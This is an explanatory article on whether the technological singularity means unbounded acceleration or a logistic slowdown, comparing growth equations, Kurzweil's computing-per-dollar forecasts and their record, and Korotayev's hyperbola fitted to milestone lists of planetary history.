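# Whether the technological singularity means a logistic slowdown or unbounded acceleration

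## The growth curves in dispute, and what "slowing down" can mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period, usually placed by its proponents in the first half of the twenty-first century, when technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human life beyond recognition. The word has had roughly this sense since at least 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled talking with John von Neumann about accelerating progress and "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Some later studies list milestones in global evolution, meaning the growth of complexity on Earth through life, human societies and technology, taken as one process. The gaps between milestones shrink so regularly that a simple curve through the data runs to infinity in the late 2020s. No one expects a real process to become infinite, so the curve must stop fitting the data at or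 before that date. The dispute is over whether change then becomes far faster than it is today, or global evolution passes a turning point and slows.

Most of the argument comes from four people. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the prediction of enormous acceleration in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster based in Lugano, compiled the milestones behind one of Kurzweil's graphs but concludes from them that a decline is coming. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov independently compiled a second list and plotted the number of milestones per year. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, fitted the same equation to both lists. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) argues that the point where the equation goes to infinity is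 best read as an inflection point, when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow.

Korotayev also complains that Kurzweil calls the historical acceleration exponential. Korotayev is right that an exponential curve has no singularity.

### Four growth curves

Each curve solves a differential equation, a rule that gives the growth rate of a quantity X (written dX/dt) from the current size of X.

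A quantity X grows exponentially when dX/dt = kX. It adds a fixed share of itself each year, so its relative growth rate is the constant k. The solution is X = X0 · e^(kt), where X0 is the starting value. Savings that earn a fixed rate of compound interest grow this way, doubling at equal intervals.

Hyperbolic growth follows dX/dt = X²/C. Doubling X quadruples the yearly increase, and the relative growth rate, X/C, rises in proportion to X. The solution is X = C/(t* - t), where t* is the singularity date. As t approaches t*, the denominator shrinks to zero and X grows without bound.

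Doubly exponential growth follows dX/dt = kX log X, with the natural logarithm. The relative growth rate, k log X, rises here too, but only about as fast as the number of digits in X. The solution is X = X0^(e^(kt)), so the exponent itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil favours this curve. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book, he argues that a network of n users serves n people and is worth about log n to each of them, which makes its total value proportional to n log n. (The equation he prints has an extra term, and its exact solution differs from the one he gives by a constant factor. The shape is the same.)

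Logistic growth follows dX/dt = kX(1 - X/K). While X is small, the term in brackets is close to one and growth is nearly exponential. As X nears the ceiling K, that term shrinks towards zero and growth slows towards a stop. The solution is X = K/(1 + (K/X0 - 1) · e^(-kt)). In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg describes an application in which X is human knowledge and K is everything there is to know. Each discovery then makes the next one harder to find.

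Every curve in the table starts at 10 and initially grows by 1% a year, except that the logistic curve's ceiling of 1,000 lowers its initial growth to 0.99%.

| Year | Exponential | Doubly exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 16.5 | 17.5 | 20 | 16.4 |
| 90 | 24.6 | 30.1 | 100 | 24.2 |
| 99 | 26.9 | 34.4 | 1,000 | 26.5 |
| 100 | 27.2 | 35.0 | infinite | 26.7 |
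| 200 | 73.9 | 242 | no meaning | 69.5 |
| 500 | 1,484 | 590 million | no meaning | 600 |
| 1,000 | 220,000 | about 10^77 | no meaning | 996 |

After 50 years, the four curves are still within about 20% of one another. The hyperbolic formula gives negative values after year 100 (−10 in year 200), which suggests that it doesn't apply there.

### Why only the hyperbola reaches infinity

The hyperbola in the table takes 50 years to double, then 25, then 12.5, and infinitely many such doublings fit into 100 years. The exponential doubles every 69 years. The doubly exponential curve also doubles at shrinking intervals, but its value squares every 160 years, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. Only finitely many squarings fit into a finite time, so the curve stays finite at every date, however large its values become.

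*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives a general test for whether a growth curve reaches infinity in a finite time. The paper is about AI systems that help to build their successors, but the mathematics holds for any growing quantity. If dX/dt = f(X), a small climb dX takes a time of dX/f(X), so integrating 1/f(X) from X0 to infinity gives the time for the whole climb. For the hyperbola, this is C/X0, or 1,000/10 = 100 years in the table. The time to reach a level X is log(X/X0)/k for the exponential and log(log X/log X0)/k for the doubly exponential curve. Both times increase without limit as X grows, although the second does so extremely slowly. The logistic curve also fails the test, because its growth falls to zero at K and it never gets past that level.

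A small change in a growth equation can determine whether it produces a singularity. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), considers equations in which growth is proportional to a power of X greater than one. With X starting at 1, an exponent of 2 gives a singularity at time 1. By the same formula, an exponent of 1.01 gives one at time 100. Super-exponential growth doesn't always produce a singularity, since the X log X equation does not, but a modeller who considers only powers of X will conclude that it does, because every exponent above one gives a singularity.

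A rising relative growth rate does not by itself establish that growth is hyperbolic. Ord imagines a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continued, the quantity would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never become infinite. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek call it a "Type I growth explosion" when the growth rate rises without bound over time, and a "Type II" explosion when output becomes infinite by a finite date. Ord adds that Type II growth is harder to reach than the equations suggest, because each cycle of a real feedback loop takes time.

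### Level, rate and acceleration

Whether a quantity X is "slowing" depends on which of its properties one measures. The level is X itself. The absolute rate, dX/dt, is how much X gains in a year, and the relative growth rate is that gain as a share of X. Acceleration is the change in the absolute rate from one year to the next. For a car, these are the distance covered, the speed, the speed as a share of the distance covered, and the change in speed.

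On a logistic curve, growth slows at different times depending on which of these properties is measured. The relative growth rate is k(1 - X/K), which falls from the start. In the table's example, it is 0.99% at a level of 10, 0.75% at 250, 0.5% at 500 and 0.25% at 750. The absolute rate at those levels is 0.1, 1.9, 2.5 and 1.9 a year. It peaks at exactly half the ceiling, around year 460. Acceleration peaks earlier, around year 330, at about a fifth of the ceiling. For more than four centuries, percentage growth falls while each year adds more than the year before, so falling percentage growth alone doesn't show whether the absolute rate has peaked.

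With milestones, the level is the number that have occurred so far. The absolute rate, or milestone rate, is one divided by the gap to the next milestone, so acceleration means the gaps are shrinking. Korotayev points out in an appendix that his fitted hyperbola describes this rate. The level follows n = A - C log(t* - t), a much gentler curve that adds the same number of milestones each time the years remaining until t* fall by a factor of ten. With world population, by contrast, the level itself followed a hyperbola until the early 1970s.

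*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) defines the complexity of a milestone as a constant divided by the gap to the next one. Up to a choice of units, this is the milestone rate, which Korotayev calls the growth rate of complexity. Modis calls the accumulated total something akin to entropy, while Korotayev calls it complexity. Modis's forecast that complexity will decline therefore means, in Korotayev's terms, that complexity will keep growing, but more slowly.

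### Four claims that all get called a slowdown

The claims run here from weakest to strongest. Beside each stands a simple curve that satisfies it and none of the stronger ones.

| Claim | Example | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| The relative growth rate falls | X = t² | Each year adds more than the last |
| Acceleration ends | A straight line | Each year adds the same amount |
| The absolute rate falls | X = log t | Each year adds less, but the level passes every bound |
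| The level reaches a ceiling | The logistic curve | Ever smaller gains below K |

For a quantity that never shrinks, each claim implies that the weaker ones will eventually hold too. A level that approaches a ceiling must eventually gain less each year, and a level that gains the same amount each year grows by a falling percentage. The weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones, so evidence that growth has become linear is not evidence of a ceiling.

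A hyperbola can also end without any of the four. Ord distinguishes three limits that might stop it. A cap on the level produces a plateau, a cap on the absolute growth rate produces a straight line, and a cap on the relative growth rate produces an exponential, which still gains more every year and has no ceiling. Proving that the curve cannot continue to infinity does not show which of these three outcomes would follow.

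Writers who expect a slowdown expect different kinds. Korotayev quotes the researcher David LePoire in support, who says in part that change will not stop, only cease to accelerate. Korotayev himself concludes more strongly that the pace of global evolution will fall over the long term, which means a falling absolute rate. Modis goes further still. He fits a logistic curve to the accumulated total, which gives it a ceiling, and in 2024 he placed the next two milestones around 2033 and 2078, with longer gaps to follow. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) says more cautiously that the rapid rise in novelty "may soon begin slowing". Taken literally, this is a very weak claim, since a rate that rises more slowly is still rising, but the bell-shaped curve he fits to the rate turns down after its peak. Kurzweil rejects even the weakest claim in the table, because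 he thinks the relative growth rate of computing power has itself been rising for a century.

### Which singularity the dispute is about

Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature:

- accelerating change
- technology that improves itself
- an intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems build still smarter ones
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a horizon beyond which prediction fails
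- a transition to new forms of organisation
- a crisis brought on by growing complexity
- an inflection point on a logistic curve, a meaning he credits partly to Modis
- infinite progress in finite time, which he says few if any people find plausible

Most usage, he found, clusters around accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion.

Kurzweil and his critics disagree about whether change will keep accelerating or pass an inflection point and begin to slow. *The Singularity Is Near* and Modis's papers share a data set, and *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that it could equally show the first half of a logistic curve or the run-up to a singularity. Infinite progress is used only to find a date. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen describes a mathematical singularity as the point where extrapolation from the numbers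 must break down, which favours neither side, although in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* he expects a higher level of organisation to emerge from the acceleration.

It also answers the common objection that the singularity is impossible because nothing physical can be infinite. Kurzweil himself writes in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book, that growth rates "will still be finite", and the book's *Epilogue* repeats that computation and memory will not reach infinite levels. Sandberg compares models that contain a mathematical singularity to theories of gravity, whose equations also contain singularities but still work away from them.

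The intelligence explosion is a partly separate matter. Sandberg doubts that long historical series can support or refute it. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it goes to infinity in finite time. Steady linear progress would be enough to produce the weak kind. Machines could therefore surpass human intelligence in a century when milestones were becoming rarer, and a correct forecast of one development would not by itself confirm a forecast of the other.

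## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his case against a slowdown on the law of accelerating returns, his claim that any evolutionary process, biological or technological, speeds up because it uses the products of one stage to make the next. He set out the argument in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and expanded it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

### Tools that build better tools

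DNA gave living things a way to record designs that worked. Much later, the Cambrian explosion settled the basic body plans of animals, and evolution could then act mainly on brains. One species with a large brain and a useful thumb began to make tools, which change far faster than genes. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Engineers now use existing computers to design new ones, and the computers work out many of the details.

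According to Kurzweil, this process increases "order", meaning how well information fits a purpose. He prefers order to complexity because a better solution is sometimes a simpler one. For instance, a shift in the pivot of the thumb made fine toolwork possible without making the animal much more complex. Order has no common unit, and Kurzweil suggests measuring it by survival for animals and by economic success for technologies. His law covers all of evolution, but he can test it closely only where good figures exist, as they do for computing.

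A single technology grows exponentially only for a while. Its growth follows an S-curve, typically a logistic curve, and levels off as the method nears its limits. By then research money is already going to possible successors. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. Transistors, which already had a market in portable radios, replaced them in computers. Kurzweil claims that each new S-curve is faster and higher than the last, so that together they trace an exponential curve. This claim needs its own evidence, because a chain of S-curves could also flatten as a whole. He expects successors to keep arriving because the process depends on better tools and new variations to try, both of which he calls "relatively unbounded".

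As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in improving it, and Kurzweil argues that this creates another feedback loop, which raises the exponential growth rate itself.

### Computing per dollar

Kurzweil's main quantitative evidence comes from computing. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the last of these. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

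Kurzweil fitted the points with a doubly exponential formula, in which calculations per second per $1,000 equal 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). The doubling times below follow from this formula.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^-5 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 | 14 months |
| 2023 | 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2045 | 10^24.4 | 8 months |
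| 2100 | 10^58 | 4 months |

The second level of growth is slow. Computing power doubles within a few years throughout, but its relative growth rate takes 57 years to double.

How fast the trend looks also depends on what one counts. Kurzweil compares the multimillion-dollar IBM machine he used as a student in 1967 with his $2,000 notebook of 2004. The notebook was 8,000 times as fast at about a thousandth of the price, so he calculates that speed per dollar doubled every 18.5 months. When he also counts improvements in memory, communications and software, the doubling time is closer to a year.

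A small model in the 2001 essay is meant to explain the upward bend. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Knowledge grows in proportion to the computing in use, which is V multiplied by spending, N. If spending is constant, this reduces to dW/dt = kW, or plain exponential growth. If spending grows exponentially, k grows with it and the result is doubly exponential. (The solution that Kurzweil prints simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², which grows more slowly, but his equations do imply the doubly exponential curve.)

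Kurzweil's own figures fit badly with his model, in which the relative growth rate of computing is proportional to spending. He reports that the semiconductor industry's revenue grew by 18% a year from 1958 to 2002, a more than thousandfold increase. Over roughly the same period, the doubling time of computing fell from two years to one, so its growth rate only doubled. If revenue is a rough guide to spending, each improvement became far more expensive, and growth kept its pace because the industry spent more. Spending cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely, and by Kurzweil's figures information technology had already risen from 4.2% of GDP in 1977 to 8.2% in 1998.

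### How he reaches 2029 and 2045

For technology as a whole, Kurzweil uses a different measure, the rate of "paradigm shifts", or major changes of method. He says this rate doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. (Strict doubling gives about 15,000.) A constant doubling time means exponential growth, but Korotayev points out that the milestones in Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" charts follow a hyperbola.

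Progress at such a pace would soon be too fast for people to follow, so some critics conclude that it cannot happen. Kurzweil replies that people will no longer be doing all the thinking. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent as today's scientists and working a thousand times as fast. They would do a thousand years of work in a year, including work on making themselves even faster.

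This reply requires machines with human abilities, which he expects by 2029. He estimated that hardware able to match a brain, at about 10^16 calculations per second, would cost $1,000 by around 2020. The software would take roughly another decade because researchers first had to work out how the brain's regions operate. The machines would then pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation.

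Kurzweil based his 2045 date for the Singularity on projections of computing hardware. He estimated the combined capacity of all human brains at 10^26 calculations per second, assuming ten billion brains at 10^16 each. In the early 2030s, he expected $1,000 to buy about 10^17 calculations per second and the world to spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. A single year's production would then match the combined capacity of all human brains. He did not count this as the Singularity, because it would not yet greatly expand human intelligence. By the mid-2040s, he projected, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, somewhat more than his 2001 formula gives. One year's production would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

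Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a newsletter essay on the book's twentieth anniversary, objects that Kurzweil never explains why the threshold is a billion rather than a million or a trillion. If his trend holds, the choice matters little, because computing that doubles every eight months grows another thousandfold in less than seven years. The date depends much more on whether the doubling time keeps shrinking.

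### Why he rejects infinite growth

Kurzweil expects growth to stay finite but become so steep that it looks infinite to people who still think at today's speed. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives the common picture of his Singularity, in which the rate of progress grows toward infinity.

Kurzweil defended this view in 2003, in an exchange with Moravec and Vernor Vinge. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, had done much to popularize the idea of a singularity. In a 1993 paper he compared the change he expected with the step from natural selection to human thought, which can test an idea thousands of times faster than evolution can.

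Moravec's models do reach infinity. They improve on an example that Ord credits to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In it, AI systems do the research that doubles computing speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Moravec found that speed need not double each time. The nth generation of machines need only be n² times as fast as the first, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on has a finite sum. Machines only n times as fast would not be enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grows without limit.

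Kurzweil thought the doubly exponential equation, dA/dt = kA log A, where A is knowledge or computing power, was more plausible because it never reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord reports that Kurzweil preferred it because he believed doubly exponential growth was already visible in the long-run data, and because he could not see how to get "infinite information processing, from a finite world".

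The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a doubly exponential curve also grows past every finite limit and so must eventually fail in a finite world. A hyperbola, for its part, needs to fit only until shortly before its singularity date. We can therefore choose between the two curves only by how well they fit the data.

### The "knee of the curve"

Kurzweil often writes that technology is reaching the "knee of the curve", after which growth becomes explosive. In *The Singularity Is Near* he defines the knee as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. His example is a lake whose owner goes on holiday while lily pads cover less than 1% of it. The pads double every few days, so after seven doublings they have multiplied by 128 and cover the lake by the time the owner returns.

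A pure exponential has no knee. Moving s years along the curve e^(kt) multiplies every value by e^(ks), so all stretches of equal length have the same shape once the vertical axis is rescaled. A knee appears shortly before the end of the graph, wherever the graph ends. An exponential plotted up to 1950 appears to take off in the 1940s, while the same curve plotted up to 2050 appears flat until the 2040s. On a logarithmic scale, the curve becomes a straight line. Kurzweil's doubly exponential curve does bend upwards on that scale, but its logarithm is an exponential, so the apparent knee again depends on the axes.

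The lily pads' growth curve has a knee only relative to the size of the lake, whose owner notices the pads when they cover a visible share of the water. Computing might likewise become noticeable as it nears the capacity of a human brain. Kurzweil could reasonably call that a turning point in the effects of computing, but its relative growth rate would not change.

### How high the physical limits are

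The most common objection to any exponential forecast is that growth must eventually reach a limit. Kurzweil calls this the criticism from Malthus, after the economist who argued that population would outrun the food supply. He accepts the principle and gives the example of rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. He replies that computing has limits too, but that they are far too high to prevent the Singularity.

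Kurzweil bases his lower estimate of how much a kilogram of matter could compute on an ordinary rock. A kilogram of rock contains about 10^25 atoms, whose states could hold 10^27 bits. Each bit changes about 10^15 times a second, making 10^42 changes a second, though these do no useful computation. He argues that the same mass organized as a computer could perform that many calculations. Heat is an obstacle, because a computer releases some whenever it erases a bit. Designs that keep every intermediate result and then run backwards avoid most of the erasing, although correcting errors and reading out answers still take energy. His upper estimate comes from the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated from the total energy in a kilogram of matter that it could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Reaching that limit would mean controlling the energy of a thermonuclear explosion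 inside a one-litre box, so Kurzweil expects a figure between the two.

| Quantity | Calculations per second |
|---|---|
| One human brain | 10^16 |
| All human brains | 10^26 |
| Computers built in 2045, by his forecast | 10^35 |
| One kilogram of matter | 10^42 to 10^50 |
| All computing in 2100, by his forecast | 10^69 |
| The universe | 10^90 |

If these estimates are even roughly right, physics does not rule out the computing that he expects in 2045, but they do not show that engineers will build it. An S-curve can level off anywhere below the physical limit, because of cost or because good ideas run out, and a very high limit is weak evidence against either.

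Kurzweil also expects exponential growth in computing to end. He writes that it "will hit a wall" in the twenty-second century, once intelligence has put the matter and energy around it to use. Further growth would need matter from ever farther away. If nothing can travel faster than light, the volume within reach grows only as the cube of time, so computing would gain more each year but by a falling percentage. That is a slowdown in the weakest of the four senses. Kurzweil would bet that there is a way around the speed of light, though he calls this speculation. He and his critics therefore disagree mainly about when growth will slow and how much will change before it does.

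### His record so far

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made many forecasts for 2009 and 2019, which volunteers from the online forum LessWrong later scored. As Letters from Prometheus reports, they judged 42% of 172 forecasts for 2009 true, 46% false and the rest too vague to score. Of 105 forecasts for 2019, they judged 24% true and 67% false. Many of the forecasts for 2009 that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020, so he was often right about the direction but too early.

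In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers would disappear, glasses and contact lenses would write images onto the retina, and fast wireless connections would be available everywhere at all times. Mobile internet access was spreading by 2009, but people still viewed the internet on screens.

His economic forecast did worse. In the 2001 essay he argued that the underlying rate of economic growth would keep doubling about every decade, and that productivity was just entering the steep part of its curve. US productivity grew by 36% between 1990 and 2004 but only 18% between 2005 and 2019, according to Letters from Prometheus. Faster computing did not speed up the whole economy as he expected.

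The computing trend matters most because the 2045 date depends on it. The formula gives 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000 in 2023. Kurzweil's own data in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), again according to Letters from Prometheus, show roughly 10^14, about a hundredth of the formula's figure. The formula projected 10^14 for late 2016, so computing was more than six years behind. The 2001 projection already assumed the less demanding calculations used in neural networks, so a change in what counts as a calculation doesn't explain the gap.

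Getting from the formula's value for 2000 to 10^14 in 2023 takes one doubling every 18 months. This figure is rough because the starting point is a fitted value and the shortfall is rounded. Still, it is slower than the yearly doubling that Kurzweil reported in 2001, when he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. Exponential growth has continued, but these figures don't support the second level of growth. If the doubling time stayed at 18 months, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second in the early 2080s instead of the mid-2040s.

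*The Singularity Is Nearer* keeps the dates 2029 and 2045, though Letters from Prometheus notes that it no longer gives numerical projections for computing per dollar. Kurzweil now ties 2045 to brain implants with millions of channels, which would let people merge with AI. The 2029 forecast is still unresolved, and it doesn't depend on his price trend alone. If computing is more expensive than he predicted, developers can make up for it by spending more, and AI has advanced quickly even though hardware has fallen behind his schedule.

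## The hyperbola fitted to milestones of planetary history

Kurzweil's figures for computing cover only about a century, but the claim that evolution as a whole has been speeding up rests on lists of milestones that go back billions of years. Korotayev fitted a hyperbola to two such lists, and much about the curve depends on how their compilers chose the milestones.

### The two lists

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, first drew up 20 milestones in a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics objected that the choice could be biased. He then gathered 12 lists from other people and institutions, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, the American Museum of Natural History and the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. He added a thirteenth list of his own, partly because the others had little on the twentieth century. Modis grouped the 302 dates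 in these lists into clusters and took the peak of each cluster as the date of one milestone. This gave him 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. Kurzweil left out the Big Bang and plotted the other 27.

*Scaling law of the biological evolution* (Panov, 2005) lists 19 "biospheric revolutions", starting with the origin of life. Panov counts civilization as the latest stage of the biosphere, and a Russian version from the same year adds a twentieth revolution, the collapse of the Communist bloc. He writes that there is no exact method for choosing such events, calls his list a hypothesis, and allows each date to move by up to 30%.

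The table pairs some entries from the two lists. Modis counted years back from 2000. Where Panov gives a range, the table shows the midpoint, which Korotayev's fit also uses.

| Modis | Panov |
|---|---|
| Milky Way and first stars, 10 billion years ago | no entry |
| Origin of life, 4 billion years ago | Origin of life, 4 billion years ago |
| First cells with nuclei, 2 billion years ago | Oxygen crisis, 1.5 billion years ago |
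| Cambrian explosion and first land plants, 430 million years ago | Cambrian explosion, 550 million years ago |
| First flowering plants, 139 million years ago | no entry |
| First stone tools, 2.2 million years ago | First stone tools, 1.8 million years ago |
| Agriculture, 11,000 years ago | Agriculture, 10,500 years ago |
| Fall of Rome, zero and decimals, 560 CE | Start of the Middle Ages, 515 |
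| Renaissance and printing, 1461 | Printing and manufacture, 1500 |
| Industrial Revolution, 1775 | Steam and electricity, 1835 |
| Modern physics, cars and aeroplanes, 1900 | no entry |
| Transistor, DNA structure and nuclear energy, 1950 | Information revolution, 1950 |
| Internet and human genome, 1995 | Collapse of the Communist bloc, 1991 |

### From gaps to a curve

Kurzweil plotted the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone occurred, on two logarithmic axes. The points fall close to a straight line. Panov plotted the milestone rate instead. In Modis's list, for example, 6,093 years separate agriculture from the wheel and writing, so the rate at the start of agriculture is 1/6,093, or about 0.00016 milestones a year.

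Korotayev then fitted a power law to these rates. He assumed that the rate y equals C/(t* - t)^β, where C and β are constants. For any trial value of t*, the logarithm of y plotted against the logarithm of the time remaining should then be a straight line with slope -β. He chose the t* that gave the closest fit by least squares, the standard method of making the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. For the two lists he obtained:

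- Modis: y = 2.054/(2029 - t)^1.003, with R² = 0.9989
- Panov: y = 1.886/(2027 - t)^1.01, with R² = 0.9991

R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, and 1 would be a perfect fit. Both exponents are so close to 1 that Korotayev drops them, which leaves a plain hyperbola.

The milestone rate therefore obeys dy/dt = y²/C, and it doubles each time half of the remaining time passes. With C rounded to 2 and t* at 2029, it takes these values:

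| Date | Years until 2029 | Milestone rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion years ago | 2 billion | One per billion years |
| 200,000 years ago | 200,000 | One per 100,000 years |
| 29 CE | 2,000 | One per 1,000 years |
| 1829 | 200 | One per 100 years |
| 1929 | 100 | One per 50 years |
| 2009 | 20 | One per 10 years |
| 2027 | 2 | One a year |

Korotayev finds this pattern sensible. Around the start of the Common Era, major changes came on a scale of millennia, and around the Industrial Revolution on a scale of centuries.

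Panov had used another method. He numbered his milestones n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and assumed that the time left until t* shrinks by the same factor α from each milestone to the next. Milestone n then falls at t* - T/α^n, where T is the length of the whole process. His best fit gave α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15. A hyperbolic rate also produces gaps that shrink by a constant factor, so he and Korotayev were fitting the same pattern, although their dates differ by 23 years.

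Modis had also found this hyperbolic pattern, but he called it exponential. He fitted an exponential curve to complexity, using each milestone's number instead of its date. The curve puts the next milestones 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years apart. Each gap is less than half the one before, and the infinite series adds up to about 25 years. Measured in calendar time, the curve is therefore a hyperbola that reaches infinity around 2025. He rejected it in favour of a logistic curve, partly because he thought such a future absurd.

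### The milestones due since 2000

The hyperbola can be checked against the years since the lists were made. Integrating the rate gives the expected number of milestones in any period as 2.054 × ln((2029 - start)/(2029 - end)). Between the end of 2000 and the end of 2026, the time remaining until 2029 falls from 28 years to 2, so the formula gives 2.054 × ln 14, or about 5.4 milestones. The curve fitted to Panov's list gives no finite number for this period, because it reaches infinity at the start of 2027.

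The figure of 5.4 is probably too high. Korotayev assigns each rate to the start of its gap, and a smooth curve through those points overestimates the number of milestones. Integrating the curve from the Milky Way to 1995 gives about 40, while Modis's list has 26 after the first. Stepping from one milestone to the next avoids this error. In 1995, 34 years remained before the singularity, so the next gap should have lasted 34/2.054, or 16.6 years. Repeating the step gives milestones around 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2026, so about four were due.

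Modis has counted only one new milestone where the curve implies four or five. In his update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he noted that the exponential trend predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) accepts AI as a new milestone, about as important as the internet.

This is evidence against the hyperbola only to the extent that the count is reliable. Modis expected a slowdown, but someone who expected acceleration could easily count four milestones in smartphones, gene editing, mRNA vaccines and chatbots. The lists have no rule for deciding whether a new event is big enough, and the same freedom affects every earlier entry.

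### How a list can produce the curve by itself

Suppose that the age of each milestone in a list, counted back from some date P, is a fixed fraction r of the age of the one before. A milestone at date t has age a = P - t, and the next has age ra. The gap between them is (1 - r)a, so the milestone rate is 1/((1 - r)a), or C/(P - t) with C = 1/(1 - r). This is a hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1 and its singularity at P.

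C equals 2 if each entry is half as old as the one before. Korotayev's value of C for Modis's list, 2.054, corresponds to each entry being about 51% as old as the one before.

The derivation uses only the spacing of the events. Someone who listed memorable events in their own life from 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years ago would find the same hyperbola, with a singularity today. The exponent of 1 shows only that the entries are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. A much more detailed list, with each entry 90% as old as the one before, would have a constant of 10 and the same exponent.

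The value of t* depends almost entirely on the last few entries. Multiplying any gap by 2.054 gives the time that should have remained when it began, and so a separate estimate of t*:

| Milestone in Modis's list | Years to the next | t* implied by this gap |
|---|---|---|
| Greek democracy and Buddha, about 440 BCE | 997 | 1611 |
| Fall of Rome, 560 CE | 901 | 2411 |
| Renaissance, 1461 | 314 | 2106 |
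| Industrial Revolution, 1775 | 125 | 2032 |
| Modern physics, 1900 | 50 | 2003 |
| Transistor, 1950 | 45 | 2042 |

Earlier gaps are even less informative. Lengthening the gap after agriculture by 10% would move the singularity date estimated from it by more than 1,200 years. The date of 2029 therefore comes mainly from the gaps that began in 1775, 1900 and 1950. Modis relied on his own list for the twentieth-century milestones. If he had chosen an event from 1975, such as the first popular home computer, instead of the internet, the last gap would have implied a singularity in 2001.

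When the time remaining halves at each step, the time from the last entry to t* is as long as the last gap. Any such list drawn up around 2000 with a final gap of 40 or 50 years therefore puts t* in the first half of the twenty-first century. In Panov's list, the last gap runs from 1950 to 1991, and 1950 + 1.886 × 41 is 2027, the date Korotayev found for the whole list.

### The charge of hindsight

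Critics suspect that the compilers of the milestones created the spacing, because people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones and divide them into more milestones. The derivation doesn't prove that the acceleration is an illusion, since real events might have come at such intervals.

Kevin Kelly's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium, describes an experiment by the Washington Monthly journalist Kevin Drum. Drum took one of Kurzweil's charts of milestones, which stopped about 30 years before the present, and extended its line to the present. The extended line suggested that the singularity was happening now. Kelly argues that a Benjamin Franklin drawing the same chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening then.

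Part of Kelly's argument does not apply to a hyperbola. He is discussing exponential growth, which looks equally steep wherever the graph ends, whereas a hyperbola has a fixed singularity date, t*. If milestones were objective, observers in 1800 and 2000 would calculate roughly the same t*.

The objection works only if the two observers would choose different milestones, and they probably would. Modis lists nothing between the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution, but someone writing in 1800 would hardly have left out the Reformation and Newton's physics. Fitting the hyperbola only to Modis's milestones up to 1775 wouldn't settle the matter, because he chose those from the standpoint of 2000 too.

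A list actually made long ago would be a better test. Korotayev mentions in a footnote that the American historian Henry Adams made such a calculation in 1909. Adams supposed that the length of each phase of human thought, in years, is the square root of the length of the phase before it. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, would be followed by an electrical phase of about 17 years and a final phase of about 4, ending in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000, the final phase would end in 2025.

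Korotayev remarks that Adams's date of 2025 is close to his own, 2027. But Adams got 2025 by assuming that the phase of history he was living in would last another ninety years. When he assumed that it would end near his own time, he put the singularity just 12 years ahead, much as one would expect from Kelly's argument.

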